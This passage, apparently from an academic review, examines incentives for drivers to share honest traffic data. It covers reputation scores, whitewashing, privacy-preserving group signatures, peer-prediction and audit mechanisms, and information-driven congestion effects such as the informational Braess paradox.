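Other parts of the model fit less well. When a website excludes a worker, someone else can do the task, but a road operator that excludes the only car on a mountain road gets no data there. The website also relies on the customer to judge the work. A road operator can see whether a message arrived but needs another way to check whether it is true. Finally, all workers in the basic model take one task per period and are equally patient. In one extension, customers post a task only once every four periods on average, and Zhang and van der Schaar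 give them a discount factor of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for workers, because customers tend to leave the site sooner. Drivers on the same road would differ in both how often they travel and how patient they are, and the operator would have to choose one rule for them all.

### Rewards from strangers

Drivers who benefit from a report usually don't meet the driver who sent it, so they can't return the favour. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows how a community can solve this problem by having third parties penalise members who cheat others. The third parties identify whom to penalise from labels such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. Biologists call the positive version, in which people help those who have helped others, indirect reciprocity.

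*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) simulates reputation with a simple score. In each round, one player can give up some payoff to help another. Helping raises the player's score by one point, and refusing lowers it by one. Each player has a cut-off and helps only those whose score reaches it. Players with higher payoffs leave more offspring. In one run with 100 players, helping reduced the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. After 166 generations, every player had a cut-off of zero, so they helped anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

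Some of the variations are useful for designing a driver's score. When players considered only their own score, they cooperated less than 0.1 percent of the time, because a good score brings no benefit if nobody acts on it. In longer runs, players who helped everyone regardless of score gradually spread, which let free riders return. An operator that keeps making exceptions for low scorers could let free riders return in the same way. However, strategies in the simulations spread through reproduction, and drivers change their habits in other ways.

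Nowak and Sigmund also show that cooperation lasts only if q, the probability of knowing the other player's score, is greater than c/b. The same threshold applies if roadside equipment recognises an excluded car only with probability q and otherwise serves it. Exclusion then costs the driver qb − c per trip, which is positive only if q is above c/b, or two thirds in the example. If the equipment recognises 90 percent of excluded cars, the discount factor needed with four trips of exclusion rises from 0.74 to 0.87.

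An operator has an advantage over a community because it can use a simple record of whether each car shared data, without recording the circumstances. In a community, people who punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate worsen their own records, and a simple record can't distinguish them from cheats. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this theory, explains that this problem largely disappears if people can punish by walking away, because nobody is tempted to walk away from a cooperative partner. An operator that punishes by withholding its service is in a similar position.

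### Reward and respect

In all these models, a good score matters only because of the treatment it brings, but people also care what others think of them. Brennan and Pettit (2004) argue in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* that the desire for esteem helps to enforce social norms, and that it still does so online when people use pseudonyms. A pseudonym weakens the effect, because its owner can drop it or show different sides to different audiences.

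The two motives call for different designs, because a private score can bring a toll discount but only a public one can bring esteem. A public league table of helpful drivers would cost little and might motivate people who drive the road too rarely to care about later service. But it would also reveal who drives a lot, and perhaps where, which would make sharing more of a burden.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether people cooperate because they fear punishment or because they want to be well thought of. Wolitzky describes an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, in which people were more generous to members of their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who they were. The researchers attributed this to fear of later punishment, but the other motive might produce the same pattern.

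### Escaping a bad score

The argument so far depends on drivers being unable to shed a bad score. If a driver can open a new account for free, exclusion is no threat. Economists and computer scientists use the term "whitewashing" for opening a new account to escape a bad score.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Some members leave each period and newcomers replace them. If identities are permanent, members can trust newcomers and punish only those who cheated in the previous period. This rule fails when new identities are free, because a cheat can come back as a trusted newcomer.

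Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to cooperate with established members who sometimes cheat them in return. Starting again as a newcomer is then worse than behaving well. But genuine newcomers get the same treatment, which reduces the average payoff by about 5 percent if 10 percent of the population leaves each period. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no other equilibrium gives a substantially higher average payoff.

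This means that a road operator can't treat a newcomer much better than a driver returning from exclusion. The operator could make new drivers wait four trips for the service, or have them share data on one probation trip without receiving it. Friedman and Resnick's result supports probation, because dues that benefit other members waste less than a slow start that benefits nobody. Probation would deter someone who plans to drive the road only twice, because they would lose 1 on the first trip and gain only 0.5 on the second. The same driver would gain nothing by joining under the four-trip wait, because they would neither share data nor receive the service.

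A worse version of the problem appears in *Onionchain* (2019), which proposes storing vehicle reputations on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Other cars may ignore messages from a newcomer with a low score, so the newcomer may never get a chance to raise it. A newcomer can avoid this if the score depends on something that doesn't require anyone's trust, such as the verifiable vehicle miles travelled in Proof of Travel.

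An operator could also charge an entry fee. Friedman and Resnick object that a fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating may keep out the poor. They mention a refundable bond as an alternative, but note that it needs a central authority to decide who forfeits it. This requirement was a serious obstacle on the internet, but a road operator is already such an authority. A bond would still be hard on people who can't spare the cash.

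How much whitewashing to expect depends on what the score is tied to. A driver can get a new email address for a navigation app in a minute, but a new registered car is expensive, so a score tied to the registration is much harder to escape. A score tied to the registration is also much easier to trace to a person.

### The conflict with pseudonym certificates

A pseudonym certificate is a short-lived digital identity that lets a vehicle prove it is legitimate without being tracked. The car replaces its certificates regularly so that someone listening by the road can't connect this morning's messages with last night's. A reputation requires that connection, because somebody has to know that the car asking for priority today is the one that shared data yesterday.

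The conflict can weaken drivers' incentive to share data. *Private reputation retrieval in public* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier scheme in which each car attached a certificate with its score to every message. An attacker could link the messages and follow the car, which might make drivers less willing to take part. Suppose this tracking raises the burden of sharing from 1 to 1.2 in the running example. The net gain per trip then falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and four trips of exclusion no longer deter a lapse at any discount factor below 1.

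*BARS* (2018), one of several proposed cryptographic remedies, uses public keys as pseudonyms for vehicles and hides the link between each key and the owner's identity. It also records every broadcast message on a blockchain as lasting evidence for the reputation score. Hiding the owner's name gives limited protection if the messages under one key trace a route from a house to an office. Changing keys often would break up the trail, but someone would have to transfer the score from each old key to the new one, and that party could still track the car.

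Chen and colleagues address this with a group signature, which proves that some member of a group signed a message without showing which member. Their scheme works in the following steps:

1. A central authority registers the car and gives it a secret signing key.
2. When the car passes a wireless access point, perhaps once a day, it collects an update that ties its key to its current score. Eavesdroppers can see the update but can't use it.
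3. The car signs its messages. Other cars can check that the sender is a legitimate member with a certain score, but they can't identify the sender or use the signatures to link two messages.
4. Cars that find out whether a message was true can report this to the authority, which opens the signature, identifies the sender and changes the score.
5. If a car misbehaves badly enough, the authority stops sending it updates, and it can no longer sign valid messages.

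Collecting scores over an open channel adds little computing time, at most 5.5 milliseconds on a slow 400 MHz processor by the researchers' estimate. The signature takes about 217 bytes, within the 250-byte requirement they give for vehicle messages.

The remaining weakness is the central authority, which can identify the sender of any message. Drivers who mainly fear stalkers or thieves would gain a lot from the scheme. Those who fear that the police will use their data to fine them for speeding would gain much less, unless the law keeps the authority separate from the police. The displayed score can also help identify a car. If 10,000 cars are spread evenly over 1,000 score levels, only ten cars share each level, so an observer who sees the same score at two junctions can guess that it belongs to the same car. With two levels, each car shares its score with about 5,000 others. Coarse scores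 therefore protect privacy better, but give the recipient less information.

Friedman and Resnick propose a different remedy for whitewashing. Each person gets a single pseudonym for each area of activity from an intermediary that checks who they are but never sees the pseudonym. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer can't read. The scheme keeps people's names hidden while preventing them from starting afresh under a new pseudonym. The intermediary could still guess which pseudonym belongs to whom by watching when new ones appear, and people could borrow friends' identities to get extra pseudonyms.

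One lasting pseudonym is a good compromise for a support group or an auction site, but on a road it links a car's movements into a record that can reveal the driver's name. A car could show its lasting pseudonym only to the operator and use group signatures over the air, but the operator would still have the whole record. The operator could reduce the risk by deleting the locations and keeping only a count of trips on which the car shared data. That would protect drivers from a later data breach, although they would have to trust the operator to delete the locations.

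### Selling the car

If a score belongs to the car, there has to be a rule for what happens to it when the car changes owners. Resetting the score would encourage drivers with bad records to transfer their cars to relatives in sham sales. Passing the score on would stop this, but an innocent buyer might then be excluded because of the previous owner's record.

Selling a reputation can also keep the seller honest until the sale, because the seller expects to be paid for a good name. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis on businesses that sell their names. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9, good standing is worth 1.72 more than the start of a four-trip exclusion. If buyers can check the score and pay for the difference, a seller who lapses on the last trip before the sale saves 1 but loses about 1.55, discounted to the time of the lapse. If buyers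 can't check the score, the lapse doesn't lower the sale price.

If a score can be traded, someone can buy a good reputation in order to misuse it. Tying the score to the driver avoids this and also keeps one hire-car customer's lapse from penalising the next. But the operator would then have to know who is driving, which makes the record more intrusive.

### Scores that never decay

Some scores only add up past contributions. If an operator gives lifelong priority to any driver who has shared data on 100 trips, drivers will share until the hundredth trip and then have no further reason to. A score based on accumulated distance has the same problem unless old distance eventually stops counting.

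Several vehicle schemes reduce scores over time. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) describes one in which a car accepts a message only if the sender's time-decaying score is above a threshold. Chen and colleagues multiply the score by 1 − t/Ψ, where t is the time since the car last collected its score and Ψ is the time at which the score reaches zero. If a car starts with a score of 0.9, the threshold is 0.6 and Ψ is 30 days, its score stays above the threshold for 10 days.

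This formula only stops a car that has misbehaved from avoiding the access point to keep using its old, higher score. A car that collects its score every day loses almost nothing, even if it stopped contributing long ago. To keep such drivers sharing, the operator has to reduce the underlying score when a car drives without sharing. The reduction should depend on the number of those trips, because a score that falls with time alone would penalise someone who spent three months in hospital.

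One option, and the basic rule of this section, is to check only whether the car has lapsed in its last T trips. In a related finding on credit records, Wolitzky reports that lenders who can see exactly when a borrower defaulted have no reason to refuse someone whose default is about to drop off the record. Borrowers anticipate this, so the effective record becomes one period shorter, and the same reasoning keeps shortening it until nobody repays. Lending can recover if lenders learn only whether the record contains any default. A public road authority bound by published rules might resist the temptation to readmit drivers early, but a navigation company that wants its customers back may find this harder.

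## Theory of honest reporting

A reputation score that only counts the trips on which a driver shared data rewards an invented report as much as a true one, and so does a payment for each report. Suppose an app pays 5 cents for a report on whether a marked spot is icy, and looking properly takes attention the driver values at 2 cents. A driver who looks gains 3 cents, but one who taps "clear" without looking gains 5. Raising the payment to 50 cents wouldn't help, because the careless driver would still be 2 cents ahead.

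Google's Local Guides program, launched in November 2015, gave people points for rating and describing places, and extra online storage for 200 contributions. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that this rewarded quantity but not quality. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* that contributors may also fabricate data, either at random or with a machine-learning model. A driver who is paid for every reading could resend the previous day's positions.

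The operator in the ice example can't see whether the driver looked, a problem economists call hidden effort or moral hazard. It also can't see what the driver saw, which is hidden information and leads to adverse selection. A driver who didn't look has nothing truthful to report, so an incentive for honesty alone is not enough. A driver who did look may still lie, perhaps to keep other cars off the road. When reports are automatic, the effort may be a fleet owner's work to keep cameras clean and calibrated.

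### Random checks and pay based on past conduct

Dobakhshari, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *A Reputation-Based Contract for Repeated Crowdsensing with Costly Verification*, address both problems with a contract between an operator and one sensor, which here could be a driver. The contract lasts for two stages, and each stage works as follows:

1. The sensor chooses how much effort to make, from zero to a maximum of x̄. Each unit of effort costs b, so maximum effort costs b·x̄. (In the previous section, b stood for the benefit of the service.)
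2. The sensor tells the operator how much effort it made, which determines how accurate its data are. It can lie.
3. The operator either accepts the claim or pays C to check it. A check always exposes a lie.
4. The operator gives the sensor a score in proportion to its claimed or verified effort. A sensor caught lying scores zero.

The first payment equals the first score. The second payment is (1 − ω) times the first score plus ω times the second score, where ω is the weight on present conduct. If ω is 1, the operator ignores past conduct. A sensor that misreports does best by making no effort and reporting the maximum.

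Let S(x̄) be the value to the operator of data collected with maximum effort. If b·x̄ is greater than √(C·S(x̄)), the operator's best choice for any given ω is to set the top score at b·x̄/ω. In the resulting equilibrium, the probabilities of a check and of an honest report in the first stage are

check = ω/(1 + (1 − ω)δ), honest = 1 − check × C/(b·x̄).

In the second stage, the operator always checks and the sensor is honest with probability 1 − C/(b·x̄). Suppose a check costs a fifth as much as maximum effort, so C/(b·x̄) is 0.2, and the discount factor δ is 0.9.

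| | Only the present counts (ω = 1) | Past and present count equally (ω = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage checks | 100% | 34% |
| First-stage honesty | 80% | 93% |
| Second-stage checks | 100% | 100% |
| Second-stage honesty | 80% | 80% |

A sensor that is certain to be checked still lies a fifth of the time. With ω at 1, the payment only just covers the cost of effort, so the sensor gains nothing from honest work and loses nothing by being caught. The operator will only pay for checks if they catch enough lies. A check costs 0.2 and saves a payment of 1 when it exposes a lie, so it breaks even when 20 percent of reports are false.

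When ω is 0.5, an honest sensor earns twice its effort cost in the first stage and an amount equal to its effort cost in the second. Together, these payments are worth 2.9 times the effort cost today. A sensor that lies saves its effort cost but risks losing 2.9 times as much, so checking 34 percent of reports is enough. Each lie caught also saves the operator 2.9 times the effort cost, so checks recover their cost when only 7 percent of reports are false. These improvements don't apply in the second stage, because the sensor has no later payment to lose.

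### Why the operator still prefers to pay at once

Reputation reduces both checks and lies, but Dobakhshari and colleagues prove that, under the same condition on b·x̄, the operator earns most when ω is 1, because reputation-based pay has to be higher. In the example, the condition requires S(x̄) to be less than five times the cost of maximum effort. If S(x̄) is four times that cost and maximum effort is the most efficient level, the operator's expected first-stage gain with immediate payment (ω = 1) is 0.8 × (4 − 1) − 0.2 = 2.2, in units of that cost. When ω is 0.5, the gain is 0.93 × (4 − 2.9) − 0.2, or about 0.8. The second-stage gain is the same in both cases.

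The equations also imply that an operator could get the same 34 percent of checks and 93 percent honesty without any memory by paying 2.9 times the effort cost at once. In this model, the improvement comes from how much a liar stands to lose, and spreading the payment over time adds nothing.

The theorem is weak evidence against using reputation on roads. A two-stage model can't show what happens when drivers expect to return for years, and the paper leaves longer relationships for future work. The model also assumes one sensor, a known effort cost, perfect checks and a linear score. The checks verify effort, such as the number of measurements, and wouldn't catch a driver who measured carefully and then lied about the result. Most importantly, the operator in the model pays in money. If the reward is instead a faster route, which costs the operator almost nothing, the operator can raise the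 stakes without the extra expense that the theorem depends on.

A public operator might also place more value on accuracy than the model assumes. The model assigns false reports a value of zero, but a false crash report could send an ambulance to the wrong place. If each lie does harm that a later check can't undo, the contract with ω = 0.5 is the better of the two once that harm exceeds about ten times the cost of effort.

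A public body could also commit itself to a published inspection rate. The 7 percent rate of lying persists only because an operator that expected no lies would stop checking. If drivers know that the public body will keep checking slightly more than 34 percent of reports whatever happens, they will always do better by working honestly than by lying.

### Using other drivers as the check

Peer prediction checks a driver's report of ice against another driver's report, so it doesn't need a camera or patrol car. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the method for people rating products and sellers.

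Suppose Ana and Ben both pass 100 marked spots. They both see ice at 4 of them, Ana alone sees it at 6, Ben alone sees it at another 6, and neither sees it at the other 84. They differ because the ice melts or is hard to spot. If the operator simply paid them for matching, Ana would have a reason to hide the ice she saw. When she sees ice, Ben sees it only 40 percent of the time, so she is more likely to match him by reporting "clear".

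Miller and colleagues avoid this by turning Ana's report into a forecast of Ben's. If she says "ice", the operator records a 40 percent forecast that Ben will say "ice" too. If she says "clear", it records 7 percent, because Ben sees ice at 6 of the 90 spots where she doesn't. The operator then pays her using a proper scoring rule, such as 1 minus the squared error, which gives the highest average payment to an accurate forecast.

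| | Ana says "ice" | Ana says "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana saw ice | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Ana saw no ice | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Ana does best by telling the truth in both cases if Ben does too, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. However, the operator must know the 40 and 7 percent figures in advance.

Peer prediction also requires another driver whose reports can be used for comparison. According to *Information Gathering with Peers* (2017), the most important condition is that the people being compared have correlated observations. This is easy to meet on a busy motorway but impossible on a mountain road with one car an hour. Shnayder and colleagues add that the theory assumes people care about their reports only because of the payment. A driver who falsely reports a jam to clear the road ahead breaks this assumption, and the payment would have to outweigh what the driver gains from lying.

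### When everyone says "clear"

There are also equilibria in which drivers don't report honestly. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls a strategy uninformative if the reports don't depend on what the person observed, for example if a driver always gives the same answer. If Ben always says "clear", Ana does best by always saying it too. Each then earns 0.996 per spot, compared with an average of 0.92 for honest reports, and neither has to look at the road.

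Shnayder and colleagues cite proofs that some uninformative equilibrium always exists. With two people and a single yes-or-no question, one of these equilibria always pays better than honest reporting. It is less clear how often people would reach it. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes experiments in which people reported honestly in some studies but colluded on uninformative answers in another.

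One solution, from Dasgupta and Ghosh, is to reward only agreement beyond chance. Ana earns a bonus of 1 if she and Ben agree about the same spot. She loses 1 if her report on a second spot matches his report on a third. The drivers don't know which spots the operator will use for which purpose. If both always say "clear", the bonus and penalty cancel and they earn nothing. If both are honest, they agree about the same spot 88 percent of the time and match on different spots 82 percent of the time, for an average payment of 0.06. When honest yes-or-no reports are positively correlated, no other strategy pays more than honesty.

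An honest driver's average payment is 0.06 times the size of the bonus or penalty, and it has to cover the effort of looking. If that effort is worth 2 cents, the bonus and penalty must each be at least 34 cents. The average payment would be only about 2 cents, but honest drivers would sometimes lose 34 cents through bad luck, which might put them off.

Reports on a scale, such as dry, damp or icy, create another difficulty. If seeing a damp road makes Ana think Ben is more likely than usual to say "icy", the two can earn more by calling every damp road icy. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other, and found that adjacent grades were often correlated in this way when there were three or more options. Their solution, called correlated agreement, also gives credit for pairs of different answers that tend to occur together. Drivers who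 report honestly then earn at least as much as they would with any other strategy, and strictly more than if they reported without looking at the road. The operator has to know which answers tend to occur together, but not how often.

### Honesty that doesn't depend on others

In the designs above, Ana's best choice can depend on what Ben does. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) gives a design that removes this dependence. It needs only twice as many shared questions as there are possible answers, so for yes-or-no reports of ice, Ana and Ben must both report on at least four of the same spots.

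The operator splits the four spots into two pairs. If Ana and Ben each report ice at one spot in a pair and call the other clear, the pair scores 1 when they report ice at the same spot and −1 when they report it at different spots. Otherwise, the pair scores 0. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores, so a driver who always says "clear" gets nothing.

*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) shows that no design based on the same measure-of-information approach can work with a fixed number of three or fewer shared reports. With four or five yes-or-no reports, the measure behind this design is the only one that works, apart from rescaled versions of it. The paper also describes a design that needs fewer than three reports on average, but the number varies and can be much higher.

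The scheme can be impractical even though it needs few reports. In the ice example, only about one in 180 sets of four spots produces a nonzero payment, and the average payment across all sets is 0.0036 units. To cover 8 cents of effort per set, the operator would have to make each unit worth more than 22 dollars. Most drivers would look carefully for months and earn nothing, and some would owe money. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that the design need not give the best incentives for effort. Aznag and colleagues reduce the variation in payments, but most sets of four spots would still contain no ice.

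### Shortcuts that drivers can share

These designs assume that a driver either looks for ice or reports without any information about the spot. Gao and colleagues point out that people can usually see something irrelevant without effort and use it to coordinate their reports. Students grading essays could use length, for example, and drivers could use whether the spot is a bridge.

Suppose one in ten of the spots is a bridge, and all drivers report ice on every bridge and nowhere else, without looking for it. Their reports always match on shared spots and match 82 percent of the time on different spots. Under the bonus-and-penalty scheme, each driver earns an average of 0.18, three times as much as an honest driver. Under the four-spot scheme, each earns nine times as much as an honest driver.

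Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If the patterns aren't known in advance, no scheme that relies only on participants' reports can guarantee that honest reporting earns everyone the most. When careful observation takes effort, every such scheme has settings where all participants would prefer the shortcut.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme, which pays everyone a flat amount and compares a random sample of reports with trusted ones. Suppose an honest report earns 20 cents more than a shortcut when the operator checks it, and looking costs 2 cents. A driver then does best by looking if the operator checks at least 10 percent of reports, whatever other drivers do. If the operator instead used the bonus-and-penalty scheme with 34-cent stakes for the unchecked reports, it would have to check about 25 percent before honesty paid as well as the bridge rule, because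 the checks would have to offset the extra money drivers earn by coordinating. Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the peer-prediction designs they examined, combining peer prediction with checks requires at least as many checks as the flat-pay scheme.

The comparison includes only the number of checks because rewards are free in the model, like grades or points, but a road operator may have to pay drivers in cash. The operator also has to check a report of ice before the ice melts, and drivers must not know which places it can check. If it relies on fixed cameras, drivers may look carefully near the cameras and guess everywhere else.

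### Comparing whole sets of data

Most V2I data are streams of routine readings rather than drivers' answers to questions. Clinton and colleagues propose comparing each contributor's whole dataset with everyone else's. Their mechanism adapts the Cramér–von Mises statistic, a standard measure of how much two sets of numbers differ.

In the simpler version, the operator sets aside some of the other drivers' readings for comparison and uses another of their readings as a test value, say 45 km/h. It then combines Ana's readings with a separate batch of other drivers' readings. If 60 percent of the comparison readings and 57 percent of the combined set are at or below 45 km/h, her loss is 0.03², or 0.0009. If she invented her data and the combined figure is only 40 percent, the loss rises to 0.04. The operator pays more for a lower loss. It can also compare several features, such as speed and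 braking, and average the results.

Ordinary statistical tests can reward some kinds of fabrication. If Ana passed a spot three times and found a jam each time, she could make her data look more typical by inventing a few faster readings. The main version of the mechanism removes this incentive. The operator uses its prior knowledge of traffic to estimate other drivers' readings from Ana's, then compares that estimate with their actual data. Since the operator has already made the best possible adjustment, Ana can't improve on it by adding invented readings.

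Honest reporting is an exact Nash equilibrium in this version, and submitting additional genuine data lowers the expected loss. With 1,000 comparison readings, the upper limit on Ana's expected loss falls from about 0.0018 if she submits 100 readings to 0.0003 if she submits 1,000.

The simpler version doesn't require prior knowledge, but its guarantee is much weaker. Clinton and colleagues prove that a driver can gain at most ¼(1/n + 1/m) by lying, where n is the number of readings in the combined set and m the number in the comparison set. With 500 readings in each, this limit is 0.001. But an honest driver's expected loss also lies between zero and this limit, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fabrication that eliminates the whole loss.

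The experiments are more reassuring. When a contributor with 500 genuine sentences added 500 written by a language model, the average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Fake pictures of flowers also raised the loss. Three standard tests also detected these fakes, but in a simulation with yes-or-no data, each rewarded at least one kind of fabrication that the main version penalised.

For roads, the most doubtful assumption is that everyone's data come from the same distribution. Speeds on a motorway and on an icy lane have different distributions, so an honest driver on the lane would look like a cheat. The operator could compare only cars on the same road at the same time, but then it would often have too few readings. The first driver to report a new jam honestly would also score badly, although that report is the most useful.

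### Penalties for repeated poor data

Companies with large fleets can supply traffic data under contract, so a city can inspect and fine them. *A Reliable Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Traffic State Estimation* (Zhan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) considers mobility companies that save money by sending random or old data instead of live readings. The city trains a model on a small amount of drone footage to recognise good data. It fines any company it catches sending bad data, and the fine is much larger if the company is caught twice in a row.

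In the simulations, the city pays 150 dollars for each settlement cycle, an inspection costs 300, the basic fine is 250 and the repeat fine is 2,750. Without the repeat fine, the company sends poor data 75 percent of the time in equilibrium. As in the contract of Dobakhshari and colleagues, this is the rate at which inspections break even, because each one that finds poor data recovers 400 dollars in fines and withheld pay.

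If there is a 25 percent chance that the city caught the company last time, the repeat fine adds an average of 625 dollars to what the city recovers by inspecting poor data. The equilibrium rate of poor data then falls to 300/1,025, or 29 percent. The paper's formula gives 34 percent because it mistakenly leaves out the withheld payment of 150 dollars, which the one-round formula includes. This error makes the repeat fine look less effective.

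Zhan and colleagues tested the scheme using drone recordings of vehicle movements in central Athens during four weekday morning peaks. Genuine data scored about 1.1 on the inspection model, but the score fell below zero when a fifth of the readings were replaced. In most of the simulations, companies almost stopped sending poor data and the city almost stopped inspecting, but a very large repeat fine led the city to keep inspecting for the revenue. If companies initially sent poor data more than 60 percent of the time, the city kept inspecting them even after they had reformed, and the inspections cost more than they were worth.

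Based on the paper's figures, a cheaper approach may work. Sending poor data saves the company only about 63 cents per cycle, so a city that committed to inspecting one cycle in 600 would make it unprofitable, even without the repeat fine. Assigning blame is harder. When Zhan and colleagues added enough noise to genuine data to imitate a less accurate provider, the score also fell below zero, so an inspection can show that data are poor, but not whether the company was lazy or had bad equipment.

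## Theory of shared information and congestion

Honest data from every car wouldn't guarantee better traffic. Each driver uses the data to find their own quickest route, and a good route gets slower as more drivers hear about it and take it. Drivers also have little reason to try a road that looks congested, so the operator may never find out that it has cleared.

### How news of a road can make trips longer

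*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example of information that harms the drivers who receive it. In a version converted into cars and minutes, 4,250 commuters drive from a suburb to a city each morning. They can take a bypass the whole way or go through a town between them, with two roads in and two out.

| Road | Minutes when x thousand cars use it |
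|---|---|
| Mill Road, into the town | 5x |
| Hill Road, into the town | 7.5 + 10x |
| Bridge, out of the town | 13.3x |
| Tunnel, out of the town | 20 |
| Bypass | 10x |

Ana is one of 3,250 drivers who know about Hill Road, the bridge and the bypass. Ben is one of 1,000 who know about Mill Road, the tunnel and the bypass. At first, 750 of Ana's group take Hill Road and the bridge, and the other 2,500 take the bypass. Ben's whole group takes Mill Road and the tunnel. Every trip takes 25 minutes, so nobody gains by switching.

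Then an app tells Ana's group about Mill Road. It is faster than Hill Road, so more of them go through the town, and 1,500 now take Mill Road and the bridge. This slows Mill Road for Ben's group, who all move to the bypass. Every trip now lasts 27.5 minutes. Ana can't get the lost time back by ignoring the app, because Hill Road and the bridge now take 27.5 minutes too. The same would happen if her group had known about Mill Road but thought it was blocked until other cars' data showed it was open.

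The example is a variant of a paradox that the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, in which a new road slows everyone down. *On Information Controls* (2026) uses Braess's original network to show the effect of information. When drivers learn of an existing link that takes no time to cross, the travel time of each trip rises from 1.5 to 2 units.

### Which networks are safe

Acemoglu and colleagues prove which road layouts prevent the paradox. They call a network linearly independent if every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. Information can't harm its recipients in such a network, or in several of them joined end to end. In any other layout, some combination of traffic and travel times produces the paradox. Without the bypass, the paradox couldn't occur in the example, because the two roads into the town form one linearly independent network and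 the two roads out form another. The bypass breaks the condition by skipping the town, where the two networks join.

Few real road networks meet this condition, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. But a network that fails it can produce the paradox without necessarily doing so. If half as many people from each group drove to the city, news of Mill Road would cut everyone's trip from 17.1 to 13.8 minutes.

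It is hard to say how often the paradox occurs. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have observed Braess's original version in New York, Boston and Seoul. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) cites a proof that this version is likely to occur in a natural model of random networks. Both findings concern changes to roads, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of sharing information.

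Uneven knowledge makes the problem possible in more road networks. If Ben's group had already known every road, telling Ana's group about all of them couldn't have made her trip longer. This holds for any network in which no two routes use the same road in opposite directions. An operator that reserves route information for drivers who share data creates uneven knowledge and could harm the drivers it meant to reward. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) extends the analysis to drivers who consider only the routes they remember or that an app shows them.

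### Roads that drivers learn about by using them

In the commuting example, travel times depend only on traffic. Real roads also have accidents and ice, and the operator may hear about these only from drivers who pass them. Li and Duan (2025), in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, model a choice between one safe road and several uncertain ones. Each uncertain road switches at random between a good state, in which delays shrink, and a bad state, in which they persist or grow. Each short period works as follows:

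1. The platform publishes the expected travel time on every road, along with its hazard belief x for each uncertain road, meaning the probability that the road is in the bad state.
2. A driver arrives with probability λ and takes the road with the shortest expected time.
3. A driver on an uncertain road reports whether they saw a hazard, such as ice or a jam. Hazards are more common in the bad state, but one report doesn't settle the matter.
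4. The platform updates x using Bayes' rule. It learns nothing about roads that nobody took.
5. It estimates each road's next travel time by multiplying the current one by a coefficient, and adds a fixed delay if a driver has just taken the road. The coefficient is α on the safe road. On an uncertain road, it is α_L (below 1) in the good state and α_H (1 or more) in the bad state.
6. It adjusts x for the chance that the road has changed state.

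Suppose x is 50 percent, and drivers see a hazard 80 percent of the time in the bad state and 20 percent in the good state. A hazard report raises x to 80 percent, and a report of a clear road lowers it to 20 percent. With α_L at 0.3, α_H at 1.5 and a fixed delay of 2 minutes, a 20-minute trip becomes 27.2 minutes after a hazard report or 12.8 minutes after a clear one.

Selfish drivers make two opposite mistakes. They avoid an uncertain road when it looks slow, even though a driver who risked a slow trip might find that the road has cleared and save time for everyone who follows. A driver who tries the road provides a public good, just as a driver who shares data does. When the road looks good, too many drivers take it, because they ignore the delay each of them adds for the next driver.

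Li and Duan prove that selfish drivers explore too much when x is below a certain threshold and too little when it is above. The threshold lies between (α − α_L)/(α_H − α_L) and the fraction of time the road is in the bad state. If α is 0.6 and the road is bad half the time, the threshold is between 25 and 50 percent.

### The worst case under selfish routing

The price of anarchy is the total cost when everyone chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest total cost achievable. Li and Duan look for the highest ratio under any settings of their model. They use a discount factor, here written ρ, for the weight a planner gives to delays one period later. Under selfish routing, they prove that the price of anarchy is at least

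1/(1 − ρ^(1/λ)).

With ρ at 0.95 and a driver arriving every period (λ = 1), selfish drivers' total discounted travel time is, in the worst case, 20 times what a planner could achieve. Suppose a safe road and an uncertain road both have an expected travel time of 10 minutes, and selfish drivers always take the safe one. Their discounted total is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 20 ten-minute trips. A planner would send the first driver down the uncertain road, find it clear and send everyone else the same way. In the worst case, later trips take almost no time, so the planner's total is about one ten-minute trip.

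No real road is that fast. If a clear run took 5 minutes, the planner's total would equal 10.5 ten-minute trips, and the ratio would be only 1.9. Scouting is also less valuable when conditions are less predictable. *When Congestion Games Meet Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Li and Duan, 2022), an earlier version with a driver in every period, assumed that the chance of a road changing state was fixed. The 2025 paper lets that chance vary, and if it can vary by up to 0.2, the bound falls from 20 to about 16.

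### Showing travel times only some of the time

Hiding all information doesn't help. Uninformed drivers judge the uncertain roads by their long-run average, so they may keep joining a jam on a road that is usually clear. The price of anarchy then has no upper limit.

Li and Duan propose selective information disclosure instead. The platform always recommends the road that is best for traffic as a whole, but it shows travel times only in one situation. If an uninformed driver would take an uncertain road when the safe one is best for everyone, the platform shows the current times so that the driver can see the jam. Otherwise, it hides them. It never shows its hazard beliefs or past reports. The price of anarchy is then at most

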